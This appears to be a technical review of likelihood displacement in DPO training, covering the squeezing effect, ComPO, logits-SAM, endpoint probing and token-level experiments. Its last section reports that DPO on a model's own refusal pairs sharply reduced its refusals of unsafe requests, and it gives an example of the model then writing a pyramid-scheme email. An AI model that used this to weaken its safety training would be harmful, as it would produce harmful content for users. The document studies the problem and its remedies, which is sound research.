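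Each ComPO step makes 1,600 to 1,800 small random changes to the weights of the output layer, one at a time. For each change, a "comparison oracle" checks whether the chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely. The algorithm adds up the changes that achieved both, subtracts the rest, and keeps only the largest 1% or so of the entries in the result. It then moves the weights a short way in that direction. If 20% or fewer of the changes succeeded, it skips the step.

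A small step in a random direction makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely with probability θ/360°, where θ is the angle between the gradients of their log-probabilities with respect to the output layer. This success rate is 25% when the gradients are at right angles and about 9% when their cosine is 0.83, as in the previous section's example. ComPO's 20% threshold corresponds to an angle of 72°, or a cosine of 0.31, so ComPO should tend to skip the pairs whose gradients are most alike, which would make it partly a filter too. The paper reports average success counts from 242 to 591 for ten noisy pairs. If each count is out of 1,600, three pairs fall below the threshold.

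The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The judge differs from the one in the MixDPO experiments, so the two papers' scores aren't comparable.

| Model | DPO on all pairs | DPO on clean pairs | DPO on clean pairs, then ComPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base | 9.71% | 9.41% | 11.66% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 24.14% | 23.89% | 26.17% |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 4.14% | 4.28% | 5.39% |
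| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 32.59% | 32.92% | 35.79% |

Discarding the noisy pairs made little difference, while adding ComPO improved all four models by 1 to 3 percentage points. Results on other benchmarks were mixed. On Arena-Hard, Mistral 7B Instruct won 14.4% of comparisons after ordinary DPO but 10.5% after DPO on clean pairs combined with ComPO. The paper suggests that shorter answers may explain the drop, because Arena-Hard doesn't correct for length.

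The paper also reports how the log-probabilities of one noisy pair changed in each of two models. In one run with Llama 3 8B Instruct, the log-probability of the chosen response rose from −46.761 to −46.728, and that of the rejected response fell from −47.410 to −47.520. Both moved in the intended direction, but the chosen response became only about 3% more likely, which could hardly reverse a large fall caused by DPO.

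Another experiment tested whether DPO needs to exclude the noisy pairs. ComPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 27.03% when it started from a Mistral 7B Instruct model trained with DPO on all pairs, and 27.14% when it started from one trained with DPO on only the clean pairs. At least by this measure, including the noisy pairs in DPO made little difference after ComPO.

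## The squeezing effect of negative gradients

DPO can also lower the probability of texts that resemble neither response in a pair. Ren and Sutherland found this even for random strings of words, which similarity between the two responses can't easily explain. They attribute the drop to a "squeezing effect" caused by the softmax. When training pushes down a token that is already unlikely, most of the freed probability goes to the token that was already most likely, and most other tokens lose probability too.

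### How one update changes other predictions

Let u be the context of a training step, meaning the prompt and the response so far, and let o be any other context. Ren and Sutherland split the effect of the step on the next-token log-probabilities in o into three factors:

change in ln π(·|o) ≈ −η × A(o) × K(o, u) × G(u)

G lists the derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits in u. For SFT, these are the predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted from that of the correct token, so G shrinks as the prediction improves. K is a matrix of inner products between the gradients of the logits in the two contexts and determines how much of a change in u carries over to o. A converts the resulting logit changes into changes in log-probability by subtracting their probability-weighted average from each.

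Ren and Sutherland illustrate K with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Training on an image of a 4 also raises the predicted probability of "4" for images of a 9, because the two look alike and K is large. The effect on dissimilar digits is small. For DPO, the formula has one K × G term for the chosen response and another, with the opposite sign, for the rejected one. The analysis assumes that the relative sizes of K for different contexts stay fairly stable during training.

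### A single softmax

The squeezing effect already appears in one context with a fixed hidden embedding h, when training changes only the unembedding matrix. A step against token y then changes the logits z as follows:

change in z_y = −s × (1 − p_y)

change in z_i = s × p_i for every other token i

Here p_i is the current probability of token i, and s is the learning rate times ‖h‖², so a higher learning rate or a longer embedding makes the effect stronger. Only the logit of y falls, while the others rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely token among them has the largest increase.

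Suppose five tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01, and training takes one step with s = 1 to lower the probability of the last token. The softmax multiplies each probability by the exponential of its logit change, then divides by the new total. For the first token, the multiplication gives 0.60 × e^0.60 = 1.093. The total is 1.570, so the token's probability rises from 0.60 to 0.696. The table also shows what happens when the step targets a more likely token instead.

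| Before | After pushing down the 0.01 token | After pushing down the 0.25 token | After pushing down the 0.60 token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.696 | 0.796 | 0.454 |
| 0.25 | 0.204 | 0.086 | 0.363 |
| 0.10 | 0.070 | 0.080 | 0.125 |
| 0.04 | 0.027 | 0.030 | 0.047 |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.011 |

When the step targets the rarest token, only the top token becomes more likely. Its probability rises by 0.096, of which 0.008 comes from the target. The rest comes from the three tokens in between, whose logits all rise, but by less than the top token's. The 0.10 token loses 30% of its probability in this case and 20% when the step targets the 0.25 token. When the step targets the top token, every other token becomes more likely.

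### Guarantees and tendencies

Two parts of this pattern hold for any starting probabilities and step size: the target loses probability, and the likeliest of the other tokens gains it. A token gains probability if the exponential of its logit change is above the probability-weighted average of those exponentials, and loses probability if it is below. The target has the smallest logit change and the likeliest other token has the largest.

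The fate of the remaining tokens depends on the distribution. For a small step, the change for any token other than the target is

change in ln p_i ≈ s × (p_i + p_y − Σ p_j²)

where the sum runs over all tokens. A token therefore gains only if its probability is above Σ p_j² − p_y. In the example, Σ p_j² is 0.434, so the cutoff is 0.424 when the step targets the rarest token and 0.184 when it targets the 0.25 token. When it targets the top token, the cutoff is negative and all the others gain.

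The formula reproduces the tendencies that Ren and Sutherland describe. Likely tokens tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it. The cutoff is higher when the distribution is concentrated on a few tokens, because Σ p_j² is larger, and when the target is rarer. If all tokens are equally likely, the cutoff is zero and the probability lost by the target spreads evenly over the others. Language models are usually far from that case because they concentrate their predictions on a few of the tens of thousands of tokens in their vocabularies. In a simulation with 50 options, Ren and Sutherland pushed down one with a probability of about 10⁻⁵. The top option gained a lot of probability, and even fairly likely options lost a lot.

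### Why off-policy data makes it worse

Ren and Sutherland expect on-policy data to help because the cutoff is higher for rare targets. A rejected response from another model or a person probably contains more tokens that have low probability under the model being trained, and pushing those tokens down causes stronger squeezing.

The same reasoning suggests why long SFT on the chosen responses makes the later decline steeper. This training concentrates the model's predictions and eventually makes the rejected responses less likely, and both changes raise the cutoff. The squeeze should also get stronger during DPO as rejected responses become less likely, although each pair's weight also shrinks. But squeezing can't be the only cause of displacement, because chosen responses also lost probability in several experiments with on-policy pairs.

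### Why the push on the chosen response doesn't cancel it

The derivation so far leaves out the chosen response. If the chosen and rejected tokens follow the same context, the squeeze disappears because the terms proportional to p_i cancel. The step then adds s to the chosen token's logit and subtracts s from the rejected token's. If the 0.10 token is chosen and the 0.01 token is rejected, the five probabilities become 0.515, 0.214, 0.233, 0.034 and 0.003. The top token now loses probability, and the chosen token's probability more than doubles. This agrees with Razin and colleagues' proof that a single pair of one-token responses can't displace the chosen token while the hidden embedding is fixed.

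In the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) acknowledges the cancellation but argues that it is exact only at the first token where the responses differ. If one response starts "I think" and the other "I don't believe", their later tokens have different contexts, so a downward push in the rejected response's context has no equal upward push to offset it.

Ren explains the chosen response's falling likelihood by the effects of other pairs in the dataset. Training on a chosen response pushes its likelihood up strongly, and training on the rejected response in the same pair pushes it down less strongly. Rejected responses to other prompts add many small downward pushes. Ren argues that the effects of downward pushes accumulate because they all move probability toward tokens that are already likely, whereas upward pushes mostly affect similar texts and are spread over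 many different answers.

To test this, Ren trained a toy model on random sequences of 16 possible tokens, predicting each token from a fixed random embedding of the one before. Raising the probability of sequences made the predictions flatter, while raising and lowering probabilities in equal amounts made them more concentrated. So the increases and decreases didn't fully cancel, but the toy model is weak evidence about why. With random sequences, they should cancel on average, and some of the concentration may come from chance imbalances that build up over training. The experiment also can't show how large the effect is in a language model.

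### What happened in language models

Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 examples each from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the average log-probability of the chosen and rejected responses and of many other texts. These included ChatGPT paraphrases, chosen responses to other prompts, unrelated English sentences and scrambled words.

Some of the results show that training on a response also affects similar responses. During DPO, paraphrases of the rejected response lost probability faster than paraphrases of the chosen one, although the model trained on neither. The chosen response lost probability more slowly than its paraphrases, as expected when training directly pushes the chosen response's probability up.

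The likelihood of every tracked response eventually fell, though in several models the chosen response's likelihood first rose briefly. In a run with ten epochs of SFT followed by DPO at a similar learning rate, the likelihood of all the responses fell much faster once DPO began. This included the scrambled words, although pushing down the rejected response should have little direct effect on them.

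At each position in the chosen response, Ren and Sutherland took the model's most likely next token, and they added up the log-probabilities of these tokens. Over eight epochs of DPO, the sum rose from −113 to −63, a larger increase than the 40 or so that SFT had produced for the chosen responses. Ren and Sutherland call this sequence the greedy response, but as the thesis explains, the model wouldn't necessarily write it. The model predicts each token from the preceding words of the chosen response, not from the preceding greedy tokens, so the sequence may not even be grammatical. The rise shows that the model's next-token predictions became much more concentrated, as expected from the squeezing effect. Ren found a similar rise when the preceding text was a random sentence.

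These curves come from the full DPO loss, so they can't show how much of the concentration the negative gradients caused. They also don't rule out shared representations as a cause of the general decline. The comparison with SFT is the best evidence for squeezing, because a main difference between the two stages is that only DPO applies negative gradients to responses.

### SFT on both responses

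If the squeeze is strongest when the rejected response is unlikely, making rejected responses more likely before DPO should weaken it. Ren and Sutherland therefore ran SFT on both the chosen and rejected responses, then applied DPO as usual. DPO should still be able to lower the probability of the rejected responses afterward, because its loss gives more weight to pairs that the model has not yet separated.

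They tested the idea with Qwen1.5 1.8B on HH-RLHF. After two epochs of SFT on both responses, the log-probabilities of the other tracked responses fell more slowly during DPO than in the standard procedure. The greedy tokens' log-probability dropped at the start of DPO and ended well below its level in the standard run. Two AI judges then compared the models' answers to 1,000 test prompts. The table shows how often the judges preferred the model trained with SFT on both responses over the standard model.

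| Epochs of DPO | GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge | Claude 3 Haiku as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Before DPO, the new model was slightly worse, as expected after training on inferior answers. After DPO, it was better at every point, though Claude judged the models nearly tied at two epochs. The new procedure also doubled the number of SFT examples, so the extra training may explain some of the gain. A control that added the same number of other good responses would help show how much.

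The remedy is risky when the rejected response is harmful, because SFT teaches the model to produce it. In the thesis, Ren considers the method generally safe if the rejected response is only slightly worse than the chosen one, and otherwise suggests removing sensitive content first or running SFT on a varied set of acceptable answers to make the model's predictions less concentrated.

### Curvature and sharpness-aware training

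Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, analyse the same simplified softmax through its curvature. Their central quantity is the residual, the list of predicted probabilities minus 1 for the target token. They break it into components along the eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. Each eigenvalue λ measures how quickly the gradient changes along its eigenvector. To a first approximation, one step has this effect:

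pushing the target up: new component ≈ (1 − sλ) × old component

pushing the target down: new component ≈ (1 + sλ) × old component

Upward pushes therefore shrink the residual, while downward pushes make it grow, and it grows fastest where the curvature is highest. Luo and colleagues attribute the squeezing effect to this growth.

Their remedy adapts sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an existing training method. SAM first takes a small trial step that raises the loss, computes the gradient at that point, and then applies it to the original parameters. With the right sign for the trial step, the growth factor for a downward push becomes

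1 + s × (λ − ρ′λ²)

where ρ′ is proportional to the length ρ of the trial step. With s = 0.1 and ρ′ = 0.5, a component with λ = 0.4 grows by 3.2% instead of 4%, and one with λ = 0.1 grows by 0.95% instead of 1%. SAM thus slows growth most where it is fastest.

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) first takes a trial step that raises the loss. In DPO, this step makes the rejected response slightly more likely and the chosen response slightly less likely. SAM then computes the push on the rejected response as if that response were less rare. This resembles a temporary, very mild version of SFT on both responses.

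Ordinary SAM nearly doubles training time because it needs a second pass through the whole network. Luo and colleagues' variant, logits-SAM, perturbs only the output layer and added 2–3% to the training time of Pythia 2.8B. In that model and in GPT-2, logits-SAM made the chosen responses more likely, and the probability of the rejected responses fell more slowly. The most likely tokens also stopped gaining probability. The table compares win rates with and without logits-SAM.

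| Model and test | DPO | DPO with logits-SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B, HH-RLHF, against the SFT model | 70.52% | 72.28% |
| Pythia 2.8B, HH-RLHF, against the chosen responses | 56.35% | 60.51% |
| Pythia 2.8B, TL;DR, against the SFT model | 84.21% | 89.58% |
| Pythia 2.8B, TL;DR, against the chosen responses | 34.78% | 36.57% |
| Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 13.08% | 13.90% |
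| Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | 19.0% | 23.1% |

The gains are consistent but mostly modest, and they depend on ρ. The best value for Pythia was 10⁻⁴. At 10⁻³, the win rate against the chosen TL;DR summaries fell to 29.93%, well below plain DPO's. Luo and colleagues tuned ρ but kept the baseline's other settings, which gives their method a small advantage. Flatter solutions often generalise better in other kinds of training too, so the higher win rates may not be due to less squeezing.

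Luo and colleagues also trained Gemma 2B IT to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on the test prompts went from 72.3% to 70.8% with DPO and to 75.4% with logits-SAM. Filtering by CHES score gave 78.5%, and combining the filtering with logits-SAM gave 87.7%. All these rates are multiples of 1/65, which suggests a test set of 65 prompts. If so, the model refused one fewer prompt after DPO, two more after logits-SAM alone, and ten more after the combination.

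### Does the one-step picture hold over a whole run?

The derivations of squeezing describe one update at a time. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that such an effect may not last when upward and downward pushes interact over thousands of updates. Log-probability curves can't show whether it lasts, because they show only the combined result of these pushes.

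Their method, endpoint probing, separates the two. They take the fully trained model and generate its responses to prompts outside the training set. These responses are the endpoints. At each saved checkpoint from the run, they compute

score = ∇L_end · ∇L_part

where L_end is the negative log-probability of the endpoints and L_part is either the upward or the downward part of the training loss. A positive score means that a small step on that part alone would make the final model's responses more likely. Gradients add up, so the scores of the two parts sum to the score of the whole loss. The scores closely matched the actual effect of single gradient steps in both DPO and PPO.

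Wang and colleagues applied the method to four algorithms. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is an unlearning method that only lowers the likelihood of responses. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) are reinforcement learning methods, in which the model generates responses during training and learns from their scores. In the table, "related task" refers to the helpfulness prompts from HH-RLHF that they used to probe models trained on UltraFeedback.

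| Algorithm | Prompts for the endpoints | Upward part | Downward part |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | Unlearning benchmark | None | Toward the endpoints throughout |
| DPO | Same distribution as training | Toward | No clear movement toward them |
| DPO | Related task | Toward early, away later | Away early, toward later |
| PPO | Related task | Toward | Away |
| GRPO | Held-out prompts | Toward | Mostly away |

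With NPO, the downward pushes consistently moved the model toward its final responses, as the squeezing account suggests. This result is the least surprising, since nothing else in the loss could have moved the model there. With DPO, the downward pushes had this effect only on the related task and only later in training. With PPO and GRPO, they mostly offset the upward pushes, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a way to keep the model exploring alternatives.

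A part of DPO's update can be useful even if it moves the model away from the endpoints. Wang and colleagues removed the part that pushes rejected responses down early in training, or the part that pushes chosen responses up later on, and the win rate fell in both cases. They conclude that each part restrains the other at different stages. They also built a version of DPO that gradually shifts weight from the chosen to the rejected responses, and it achieved higher win rates than standard DPO on all the models they tried. If this schedule runs to its end, training finishes by only pushing down rejected responses that are already unlikely. Under the squeezing account, that should do the most damage.

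These results are good evidence that a single negative update is a poor model of DPO. They are weaker evidence against squeezing itself, because endpoint probing measures movement toward the final responses, while squeezing moves probability toward whatever is most likely at the time. Early in training, the most likely tokens may differ from the final ones, so a downward push could concentrate the model's predictions and still get a negative score. Later, they are presumably close to the final ones, so the score should turn positive, as it does on the related task. It does not turn positive on prompts like those in training, which is harder to reconcile with a strong squeeze.

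The objection is weaker for PPO. Ren and Sutherland say that their framework doesn't directly apply to PPO and that its loss avoids large downward pushes on responses that are already unlikely. For DPO, the probe would test displacement more directly if the endpoints were the chosen responses. The score of the downward part, computed over all the other pairs, would then show whether the rejected responses in those pairs make a chosen response less likely, as Ren proposes.

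## Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so if the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely, the others must together gain what these two lose. For very short responses this can be a lot, such as the 0.295 in the first worked example. For long responses it is almost nothing, because a response with a log-probability of −90, for example, has a probability of only about 10⁻³⁹. But the training step that makes a long response less likely also changes the probabilities of many similar texts, which together may account for much of what the model writes.

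Nobody can check all of these texts, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different responses of 100 tokens. Researchers look at a small fraction of them, usually in one of four ways.

| What researchers track | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of texts, such as paraphrases of the chosen response | Exact changes in the log-probabilities of those texts | Every response that isn't on the list |
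| The most likely next token at each position of the chosen response | Whether the model's predictions become more concentrated | What the model writes once it departs from the chosen response |
| The tokens that gain most at a single position | Where most of the probability goes at that position | Gains spread thinly over many tokens, and anything later in the response |
| Responses sampled from the trained model | What a user would typically see | Rare behaviour |

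Sampling is the most direct way to check the model's behaviour, but a type of response with a 1% probability has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 samples. Someone also has to judge whether each sample is as good as the chosen response.

### One prompt and one token

The lost probability is easiest to trace when each response is a single token. Razin and colleagues used 1,000 prompts from Persona, a dataset that tests models for behavioural traits, in this case a belief that the ends justify the means. Each prompt contained a statement and asked whether the model would say it.

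They first trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B with one epoch of SFT. They chose each label at random, from "No", "Never", "Maybe" and "Perhaps" for statements that fit the trait, and from "Yes", "Yeah", "Sure", "Certainly" and "Absolutely" for the others. They then trained each model with DPO for 100 steps on one prompt and one pair of tokens. They repeated this with ten different prompts and discarded runs in which the loss rose at any step, which left at least five runs for each combination of model and token pair.

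The table shows the largest average fall in the chosen token's probability between any two steps, along with notable tokens whose probability rose. A word with a leading space is a different token from the same word without one.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Fall in chosen token | Gaining tokens with a similar meaning | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | " Yes", " yes" | None |
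| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | " No" | "Yes", " Yes", " yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | " Yes", " yes" | None |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", " No" | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes", " yes", " Yes" | None |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", " Sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

When the two labelled tokens were opposites, probability moved to other spellings of the chosen word, but when they were similar in meaning, some of it moved to words that contradict the chosen one. The clearest case is OLMo-1B trained to prefer "No" to "Never". After five steps, "Yes" was among the three tokens that gained the most probability in all eight remaining runs, with an average gain of 0.40.

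This gain didn't last. By step 25, " no" had gained 0.90 on average and "Yes" was no longer among the top three in any run. At step 100, " No" and " no" had gained the most, at 0.44 and 0.40. The same happened more slowly with IPO, where "Yes" had gained 0.50 by step 25 before " no" overtook it. The early phase may still be more relevant in practice, since an ordinary DPO run passes over its data once rather than taking 100 steps on the same pair.

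The evidence from the other two models is weaker. In Gemma-2B, "Yeah" was among the top gainers at step 5 in one of ten runs, and "yes" in two, with an average gain of only 0.004. In Llama-3-8B, "Maybe", "No" and "Never" were each among the top gainers in one of five runs.

As in the models without SFT, the drop in the chosen token's probability was often temporary. In four of the six combinations, the chosen token was among the three whose probability had increased most from its pre-DPO level after 100 steps in every run. The exceptions were OLMo-1B with "No" over "Never" and Llama-3-8B with "Yes" over "No", where most of the probability went to a different spelling of the chosen word, which is benign.

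### Why the opposite answer can gain

Razin and colleagues explain these shifts with a second theorem about one-token responses, in the same simplified model that they used to derive the CHES score. For any token z other than the chosen and rejected ones,

rate of change of ln P(z) = w × [W_z · (W⁺ − W⁻) + c]

where c is the same for every such token. The inner product is the change in z's logit as the step moves the hidden embedding h. The tokens that gain most in log-probability are therefore those whose unembeddings align best with the difference between the two labelled tokens.

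The difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' unembeddings can point away from the chosen token's meaning. Unembeddings tend to encode features of meaning as directions, and similar words share many of these features. Subtracting one word's unembedding from the other's leaves only the features that differ.

Suppose the first coordinate of an unembedding measures how negative a word is, the second how common it is as a one-word answer, and the third how often it opens a full sentence. "Never" is more negative than "No" but less common as an answer, so subtracting its unembedding W⁻ from that of "No", W⁺, gives (3, 2, 0) − (4, −1, 0) = (−1, 3, 0). Moving h in this direction favours words like "Yes" that are common answers and not negative. The table adds a fourth token, "That", which is the most likely at the start. The probabilities are computed from an h of about (−0.09, 0.43, 0.40),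 and changes are in units of w times the step size.

| Token | Unembedding | Starting probability | Inner product with W⁺ − W⁻ | Change in log-probability | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (3, 2, 0) | 0.20 | 3 | −0.1 | −0.02 |
| Never (rejected) | (4, −1, 0) | 0.05 | −7 | −10.8 | −0.54 |
| Yes | (−3, 2, 0) | 0.35 | 9 | +5.5 | +1.94 |
| That | (0, 0, 3.2) | 0.40 | 0 | −3.5 | −1.38 |

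Razin and colleagues checked part of this explanation on the real models. They split W⁺ − W⁻ into a component along W⁺ and a perpendicular component, which comes entirely from the rejected token. The perpendicular component was longer for all six combinations. For Gemma-2B with "No" over "Never", the lengths were 0.16 along W⁺ and 3.14 perpendicular to it, so the push was almost entirely at right angles to the direction of "No".

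The lengths don't predict which tokens gain probability, though. In OLMo-1B, the lengths were 1.53 and 2.01 for "Yes" over "No", and 1.62 and 2.26 for "No" over "Never". The two ratios are nearly the same, but only training on the second pair made the opposite answer more likely. A direction at right angles to "No" could favour "Yes", a different spelling or something irrelevant. Determining which tokens it favours requires computing the inner product for each candidate token.

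### Evidence from full-length responses

For longer responses, the formula also includes inner products between hidden embeddings, as in the derivation of the CHES score. The signs of the coefficients on these inner products are hard to predict for an arbitrary response, so the formula can't be used to identify which kinds of responses gain probability. It does show that sharing an opening with the chosen response generally pushes a response's probability up, while sharing one with the rejected response pushes it down.

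The lost probability can also go to responses from other pairs in the dataset. In the one-token model, interference from a second pair usually moves probability toward that pair's chosen token. A model could therefore start answering one prompt with the response that annotators preferred for another.

Direct measurements are scarce. Cho and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 epochs and tracked ln(p + q), the logarithm of the two labelled responses' combined probability. It fell steadily under DPO. They conclude that probability moved to "out-of-distribution" responses, some of them irrelevant or inconsistent with the training data. The measurement shows that the labelled responses lost probability, but not which responses gained it. Even a good paraphrase of the chosen response would count as out-of-distribution here.

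The gains in probability were observed directly in a toy network with four prompts and four responses to each. The training pairs left out two of the four responses, and DPO failed to suppress some of the unseen ones.

Yan and colleagues make the stronger claim that the lost probability disperses "randomly" over unseen responses. Their evidence comes from their toy network, which had only two unseen responses, too few to distinguish random dispersion from a systematic shift. For the Baichuan2 models, they report only the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, so they are inferring the dispersion there.

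Two other results suggest that the shift isn't random. In Ren and Sutherland's runs, the model's most likely next tokens gained probability while paraphrases of the chosen response lost it. *Gradient-Gated DPO* reports that probability also concentrated on high-confidence outputs in Pythia 410M, trained on HH-RLHF, while the chosen and rejected responses both became less likely.

### The model's favourite or an embedding direction

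The squeezing account predicts that lost probability goes to whatever was already most likely under the model. *MaPPO* (2025), a paper proposing another variant of DPO, describes the effect as lowering the probability of every response except the most likely one. This claim is stronger than the softmax calculation supports, since other likely tokens can also gain probability. The embedding account of Razin and colleagues predicts that probability moves in a direction that depends on the particular preference pair.

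*Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem stating that if a DPO step makes the chosen response less likely, probability flows mainly to the model's most likely output. But the theorem places no condition on how that output's gradient relates to those of the labelled responses, and the "No" over "Never" example contradicts it. In that example, the chosen token loses probability, and so does the most likely token, "That", because "That" has no alignment with W⁺ − W⁻.

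Jian and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12 = ?" from Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct and trained the model on five correct and five incorrect ones, leaving out its most likely output. As they predicted, that output became more likely during DPO. But the chosen answers did too, so this wasn't displacement. The omitted output probably also shared much of its wording with the chosen answers, in which case the embedding account predicts the same result.

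The two accounts overlap because a token's change in probability is its current probability times its change in log-probability. Even in the embedding account, a perfectly aligned token gains almost nothing at first if its initial probability is near zero. The rise of "Yes" in OLMo-1B fits both accounts, since SFT had just taught the model to answer many prompts with "Yes" and similar words, and "Yes" was not among the top gainers without SFT. In Gemma-2B, by contrast, "Yes" gained 0.40 in seven of ten runs without SFT but was never a top gainer with it. Each token's starting probability might explain the difference, but Razin and colleagues don't report these probabilities.

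Llama-3-8B provides the best evidence that the lost probability doesn't always go to the model's most likely token. At its peak, "Yes" had a probability of 0.99, leaving about 0.01 for all other tokens. "Yes" then fell to 0.03, and " yes" finished with an average gain of 0.69. A tendency to reinforce the most likely token can't produce this shift, but a change in the hidden embedding can. This doesn't rule out squeezing in longer responses, where the upward and downward pushes no longer cancel.

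How developers should try to keep displacement benign depends on which account is right. If the lost probability returns to the answer that was most likely before DPO, the result depends mostly on how good that answer was, and better SFT should help. If the preference pair determines where the probability goes, the choice of pairs matters more, because even a model whose most likely answer was good can shift toward a bad one.

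Several experiments could separate the accounts:

- **Compare predictors.** Record every token's starting probability and its inner product with W⁺ − W⁻, then test which better predicts the change in log-probability. Changes in probability won't do, because they depend on the starting probability in both accounts.
- **Reverse the pair.** Train one copy of a model to prefer "No" to "Never" and another to prefer "Never" to "No" on the same prompt. In the embedding account, the ranking of the other tokens by their initial gains in log-probability should reverse. If the favourite is neither of the two words and gains most in both runs, that would support the other account.
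- **Freeze the hidden embeddings.** Train only the unembedding matrix on full-length responses. This removes the movement along W⁺ − W⁻ but leaves the squeeze in place, so any remaining shift toward the favourite can't come from moving embeddings.

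## How safety training can reduce refusals

Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" more likely. Razin and colleagues also tested whether something similar happens with full-length refusals, where a shift to the opposite answer means the model helps with an unsafe request.

### Training on a model's own refusals

The experiment imitates a common situation, in which a developer wants a model that already refuses most unsafe requests to refuse more of them. Razin and colleagues used two chat models from 2024, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and took unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark that measures how often models refuse. They built a separate dataset for each model:

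1. The model wrote two responses to each request.
2. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal.
3. If the labels differed, the refusal became the chosen response. If they were the same, a reward model called PairRM picked the better response.
4. 85% of the pairs went into the training set and 15% into the test set.

Each model then went through DPO on its own pairs. On the training requests, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on the test requests fell by similar amounts. The data contained no harmless requests, and no pair favoured a non-refusal over a refusal, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness is unlikely to explain these drops.

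One of the requests was for an email inviting retired women to join a pyramid scheme. Llama's two original responses each contained a one-sentence refusal, followed by an identically worded offer to help with something else. After DPO, the model wrote the email.

The chosen responses also became much less likely. Their average log-probability fell by 59 for Gemma and 48 for Llama, although the Llama figure varied widely between runs. Training with IPO also reduced refusals.

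### Why refusals can fall together

In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. Refusals tend to be very similar. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 1,000 harmful requests from another dataset, and half of its responses began "I cannot provide information". Among responses to harmless requests, only about 1% began with the most common opening.

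When two refusals are this similar, a training step that pushes one down can push down refusals in general. Suppose a gradient has just two coordinates. The first measures how much a change in the parameters favours refusing, and the second how much it favours the chosen refusal's wording over the rejected one's. If the chosen refusal's gradient is (3, 1) and the rejected one's is (4, −1), DPO moves the parameters in the direction (3, 1) − (4, −1) = (−1, 2). Taking inner products as before gives these changes in log-probability, in units of ηw:

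| Response | Gradient | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen refusal | (3, 1) | −1 |
| Rejected refusal | (4, −1) | −6 |
| Another refusal | (3, 0) | −3 |
| Harmful answer | (−3, 0) | +3 |

The margin grows by 5, as the loss requires, but the model becomes less likely to refuse, whatever the wording, because the rejected refusal has the larger first coordinate. If both first coordinates were 3, the step would change only the wording of refusals. If the chosen refusal had the larger first coordinate, refusals in general would become more likely.

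It's unclear why the rejected refusals should have a stronger effect than the chosen ones. Razin and colleagues got similar results when they picked the chosen response at random in pairs of the same type. With random labels, the upward and downward effects on refusing in general should cancel out on average at the start of training, so the imbalance probably develops later. One possible cause is that the rejected refusals become less likely than the chosen ones, which tends to make their gradients larger.

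Razin and colleagues also trained the models separately on pairs of two refusals and pairs of two non-refusals. The refusal pairs reduced the refusal rate about as much as the full dataset did, which supports the explanation above. But the non-refusal pairs had the same effect. By the same reasoning, lowering the probability of one non-refusal should make non-refusals in general less likely and refusals more likely. They conclude that both types of pair contribute to the drop, but the second result shows that the explanation is incomplete.

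Refusals may simply be easy to disrupt. Zhang and colleagues used SFT on SORRY-Bench requests to teach Mistral 7B stock refusals, then fine-tuned it further on harmless data. The share of harmful responses on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, rose from 24% to 87%. Neither stage used a preference loss, so a model can lose its refusals without likelihood displacement. The DPO experiment could be checked by training the same models for the same number of steps on preference pairs unrelated to safety. If refusals fell just as much, the similarity between the two responses in each pair would be a less convincing explanation.

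### Filtering, an SFT term and gold data

Razin and colleagues compared three remedies. The first adds an SFT term to the DPO loss. The second replaces the pairs with "gold" responses from SORRY-Bench, which various other models generated and human raters labelled. The third keeps only the 5% of the original pairs whose responses are least similar, as measured by their length-normalised CHES scores.

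| Training | Change in chosen log-probability, Gemma | Change in chosen log-probability, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Falls sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Does not fall |
| DPO on gold responses | +54.6 | +24.9 | Does not fall |
| DPO on the filtered 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rises more than with an SFT term |

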